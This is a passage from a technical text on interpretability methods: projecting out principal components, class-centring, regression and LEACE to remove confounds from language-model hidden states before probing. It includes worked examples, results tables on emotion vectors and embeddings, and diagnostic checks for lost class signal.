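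In the three-axis example from the section on algebra, neutral text would have variances of 1, 9 and 1. The first component is the nuisance axis, which explains 82% of the variance, so the 50% rule removes only that axis and keeps the class difference, whether its length is 4 or 8. The rule can fail if some of the text isn't neutral. If the length is 8 and 20% of the supposedly neutral texts belong to the positive class, the variance on the class axis rises to 1 + 0.16 × 64 = 11.2. The class axis then becomes the first component and explains 53% of the variance, so the rule removes the class difference instead of the nuisance axis.

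On Gemma, the cleaning removed 18% of the emotion vectors' variance. Hollowell used 500 neutral dialogues, which yield at most 499 components, and the top 250 are always enough to explain half of the neutral variance. Removing 250 random directions out of 4,608 would remove about 5% of the emotion vectors' variance, so these vectors overlap with neutral variation far more than expected by chance. The overlap could be confounds, emotion signal along directions that also vary in other text, or both.

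Hollowell compared raw and cleaned vectors by running PCA on the 171 vectors and correlating the first two components with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated it is) for 45 emotions.

| Hidden states | Valence, raw | Valence, cleaned | Arousal, raw | Arousal, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31 of 46 | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.619 | 0.668 |
| Input embeddings | 0.378 | 0.479 | 0.282 | 0.179 |

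Cleaning slightly improved both correlations at layer 31, but it lowered the arousal correlation at the input embeddings by more than a third. These differences are small for a sample of only 45 emotions. The 95% interval for the cleaned arousal correlation at layer 31 runs from 0.48 to 0.80. A lower correlation also does not prove that cleaning removed arousal from the vectors, because arousal can move from the second component to the third. Training a probe to tell two emotions apart before and after cleaning would be a more direct test.

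Cleaning did not remove every confound. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents for the token that scored highest on each cleaned vector. For 53% of the vectors, that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word. In a related comparison, the figure was 52% for the emotion vectors and 66% for random directions. Cleaning with neutral dialogues can remove only the nuisance variation those dialogues contain, and other kinds of text may vary in other ways.

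*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, a replication by van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), applied the same 50% rule to two smaller models with only 40 neutral stories, which allow at most 39 components. The correlation between valence and the first component of the cleaned vectors peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. In Gemma, it fell to near zero around layer 18 of 42 when the stories came from Apertus. Each layer has its own neutral components, so projecting them out could have contributed to this fall. The main results use only cleaned vectors, and comparing them with raw vectors from the same layers would show whether it did.

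*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) scores raw and cleaned emotion directions separately by AUROC on held-out text, because cleaning may discard information about sentiment. Its neutral set is much larger, at 12,810 texts. However, it chooses the layer for each model using only the cleaned directions, which gives them an advantage over the raw ones.

The number of components that the 50% rule removes depends heavily on the model. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, where two components accounted for 98% of the variance in the language experiment, it would remove one or two. In OPT-6.7B it would probably remove hundreds.

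### Components from class-centred data

A researcher without neutral text can take the class difference out of the training data before looking for components:

1. In the training folds, subtract from each example the mean of its own class.
2. Compute the principal components of the result.
3. Project the top k out of the original hidden states, which still contain the class difference.
4. Train the probe, and apply the same projection to the test fold.

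The components now come from the within-class covariance Σ, so the length of Δ no longer affects their order. In the three-axis example, removing one component deletes the nuisance axis at either length of Δ. The method fails when the class difference lies along a direction that also varies strongly within each class. Suppose the within-class variance is 16 along the class axis and 1 along all others, and the class means are 8 apart. The separation is 2 and the best AUROC is 0.92. But the first class-centred component is the class axis, so removing it leaves the probe at chance. LDA keeps this axis because it gives directions with high within-class variance less weight but doesn't discard them.

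Class-centring uses the labels, so doing it before the split causes severe leakage. With 549 examples in 2,048 dimensions, the class-centred data span at most 547 dimensions. If the researcher removes all of them, every positive example ends up at one point and every negative example at another. A probe would then be perfectly accurate in cross-validation even if the labels were random. Removing fewer components inflates the accuracy less. If the researcher class-centres and finds the components using only the training folds, the collapse affects only the training examples, and the test score remains valid.

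### A steering method that removes the class difference first

Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, use similar steps to make a model's replies more emotional. For each of eight emotions they wrote 160 scenarios and used half of them to extract vectors:

1. The model answers each scenario twice, once neutrally and once with the target emotion. The difference between the two average hidden states is the shift vector.
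2. For each emotion, subtract the mean of its shift vectors from every one of them.
3. Pool the centred vectors of all emotions, compute the principal components and project out the top k.
4. For each emotion, take the first principal component of what remains as its steering vector, and add a multiple of it to the hidden states during generation.

Step 2 removes the class difference between emotional and neutral replies because it subtracts each emotion's mean shift. This happens even if the components removed in step 3 hold only variation between scenarios, as the method assumes. After step 2, each emotion's shift vectors average zero, and no later projection can change that average. By the equal-means theorem, a linear probe trained on the projected vectors to tell the emotions apart would have no lower expected loss than a constant answer. The class-centred method above avoids the problem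 because it uses the centred data only to find the components.

Some emotional variation can survive the centring because some scenarios produce stronger reactions than others. For example, if all the shifts share a direction for emotional language, with an average strength of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, centring removes the average but leaves a variance of 9. If no scenario topic produces a larger variance, this direction is the first component, and step 3 deletes it. If several topics vary more, it may survive and become the steering vector. Even then, PCA does not determine its sign, so the formula alone is not enough to predict whether adding the vector strengthens or weakens the emotion.

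A researcher could easily test this assumption by measuring how much of each emotion's mean shift lies within the removed components and comparing this with the share expected for k random directions. Yong and colleagues do not report this measurement. They did find that steering worked on Qwen2.5-7B, where the average emotion score assigned by a language model rose from 69.5 to 84.2 out of 100 at the highest strength. But their main comparison is with unsteered output. A comparison with steering by the plain mean shift, or by a random vector of the same length, would show whether the centring and removal helped.

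The plot of the processed shift vectors also does not match the formulas. It shows a separate, compact cluster for each emotion, whereas step 2 should put all the cluster centres at the same point. Subtracting a single mean for all emotions could produce such a plot, so the code may differ from the published equations.

### Regressing out a measured variable

If researchers can measure the nuisance as a variable z, they don't need PCA. They usually fit a linear regression that predicts the hidden states from z, then subtract its prediction from each hidden state, as Di Cicco did with prompt length.

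The danger is that z may also predict the class. Let t be 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, and suppose that

h = m + tΔ + zg + ε

where g is the effect of z and ε is unrelated to both t and z. A regression of h on z alone estimates the slope

g + Δ × Cov(t, z) / Var(z)

so the subtraction takes out part of the class difference along with g. The remaining distance between the class means is

(1 − r²)Δ

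where r is the correlation between z and the class. Within-task centring is a special case with the task as the measured variable. For the tasks with 90% and 10% positives, r is 0.8, and the formula gives the same factor of 0.36 as before. In Di Cicco's data, where length alone had an AUROC of 0.657, r² would be about 0.07 under Gaussian assumptions. Regressing out length would then also have removed about 7% of the class difference, so part of the drop in the probe's score may have come from the correction itself.

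A better version regresses h on both t and z in the training folds and subtracts only the part that depends on z. The estimated slope on z equals g on average, and the class difference keeps its full length. Test examples need a value of z but no class label. This version cannot work if z completely determines the class, because g and Δ then cannot be estimated separately.

### LEACE on a nuisance label

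LEACE can erase a nuisance label such as the source or language of a text. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used it this way on document embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes for whole documents. The procedure finds the smallest linear change to the vectors that leaves them uncorrelated with the nuisance label. For a label with two values, let o be the difference between the mean hidden states of the two nuisance groups and T the total covariance. LEACE then replaces h − m with P(h − m), where

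P = I − o oᵀT⁻¹ / (oᵀT⁻¹o)

This subtracts a multiple of o from each hidden state h. The multiple is the score that a linear probe for the nuisance gives to h, so new examples need no nuisance label.

If both nuisance groups have the same share of positives, o contains only the nuisance offset. The squared separation after erasure is

s²(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the cosine between Δ and o after rescaling the hidden states so that Σ is the identity matrix. No separation is lost if the two are at right angles in this sense, and all of it is lost if they are parallel. For the best linear probe, projecting out o in the ordinary way gives the same separation, since both methods leave exactly the weight vectors perpendicular to o. LEACE's smaller distortion matters for cosines and for probes that do not adapt fully to Σ.

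Unequal class shares can make LEACE more destructive than within-task centring. In the earlier example of two tasks with 90% and 10% positives and no real offset, the task means differ by 0.8Δ. The vector o therefore points exactly along Δ, and erasing the task label deletes the whole class difference, whereas within-task centring left 36% of it. Projecting out the direction of a probe trained on the task label would also fail, because the probe would have learned the class. If the tasks also have a large offset at right angles to Δ, LEACE gives nearly the same result as within-task centring, with an accuracy of about 62%. The researcher can avoid both outcomes by fitting LEACE on a subset of the training data with equal class shares in every nuisance group.

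Fan and colleagues tested whether erasing the source helps to match two summaries of the same US Supreme Court case, one from LexisNexis and one from Wikipedia. They also tried removing the first principal component instead. The scores are the share of summaries whose counterpart appeared among the ten most similar documents:

| Embedding model | Unchanged | LEACE on source | First component removed |
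|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base | 0.414 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| MXB-large | 0.537 | 0.703 | 0.627 |
| GIST-large | 0.657 | 0.770 | 0.641 |
| MPNet | 0.566 | 0.666 | 0.552 |

In E5-base, the first component apparently captures the source, so removing it does the same thing as LEACE. In GIST-large and MPNet, removing the first component slightly lowered the score, while LEACE, which uses the label to find the direction to remove, still raised it. For summaries of Swiss court cases in German and French, the first component of the E5 embeddings separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across the datasets with matched documents, LEACE helped more when the first component explained a larger share of the variance (r = 0.79). This suggests that the nuisance often dominates the first component, but the correlation does not show what the component contains in each case.

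These are similarity tests, which benefit from removal more than trained probes do. Fan and colleagues also applied the fitted transformations to unrelated retrieval benchmarks. LEACE changed the scores very little, but removing the first component lowered one score from 0.864 to 0.012. That drop is suspiciously large for removing one direction out of 384, so the code needs checking before anyone relies on this figure.

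LEACE also needs enough examples for each value of the nuisance label. When the news articles came from dozens of sources, many with only a few articles each, erasing the source did not help.

### Checking a drop after removal

If a probe's score falls after one of these steps, the step may have deleted real class signal or removed a confound that had inflated the score. The following checks help tell which. The researcher fits the components on the training folds and takes all measurements on held-out data.

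1. **Share of Δ lost.** Calculate ‖VᵀΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖², estimating both squared lengths from two halves of the held-out data, as in the test for equal means.
2. **Separation before and after.** Compare s, because AUROC barely changes when the classes are far apart. A large loss of Δ with little loss of s means that the deleted part was of little use to a well-trained probe.
3. **A probe on the removed part.** Train a probe on the k numbers Vᵀ(h − m) alone.
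4. **Random directions.** Remove k random directions instead. In 2,048 dimensions, ten of them take about 0.5% of the squared length of Δ on average.
5. **The curve over k.** Repeat the removal for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sudden drop in s identifies the component that carries the signal.
6. **A planted signal.** Subtract the class means from the data, assign new labels by coin toss, and move the two new classes apart by a known distance along a chosen direction. Then run the whole pipeline and see whether the probe finds them.

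In the sixth check, the researcher has to subtract the class means first because the real class difference could otherwise keep the planted one from being removed. In the three-axis example with a class difference of 8, a planted difference of 7 along the third axis would survive the removal of one component only because the real difference lies along the first component. After the subtraction, the planted axis has a variance of 13.25 against 9 for the nuisance axis, so removing one component deletes the planted difference.

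Applied to the three-axis example, the checks give these results:

| Check | Length 4, one removed | Length 4, two removed | Length 8, one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Δ lost | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Separation before and after | 4 and 4 | 4 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| AUROC on the removed part alone | 0.5 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Average share lost to random directions | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| Separation of a planted signal of the same length | 4 | 0 | 0 |

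Across the values of k, the curve is 4, 4, 0 for the weaker class difference and 8, 0, 0 for the stronger one. In the last two columns, the removal has deleted whatever distinguished the classes. The planted signal shows that the pipeline would also delete a real class difference of the same length. Coin tosses determined the planted signal's labels, so it cannot have disappeared because a confound was removed.

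The first five checks cannot distinguish a real class difference from a confound, because both contribute to the measured Δ. Suppose the removed component encodes only the prompt format, the two formats are 10 standard deviations apart on it, and 90% of the positives but only 10% of the negatives have the first format. A probe on the removed part then has an AUROC of 0.90, which looks like strong evidence that the removal deleted class signal.

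To distinguish a lost confound from accidental deletion of the class difference, the researcher can score the same probe using only pairs of a positive and a negative with the same format. In this example the AUROC falls to 0.5, which suggests a lost confound. If the removed component carried a real class difference of 8, the AUROC within each format would stay near 1, which would suggest accidental deletion. A value in between suggests that the removal took some of both. If the score drops although Δ and s barely change, the cause is probably how the probe was trained, for example with a penalty that no longer suits the scale of the data.

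This comparison rules out only confounds that the researcher has measured, and it needs examples of both classes in each format. With the 90% and 10% shares, it uses only the 18% of positive–negative pairs that have the same format, so its score is much noisier than the pooled score.
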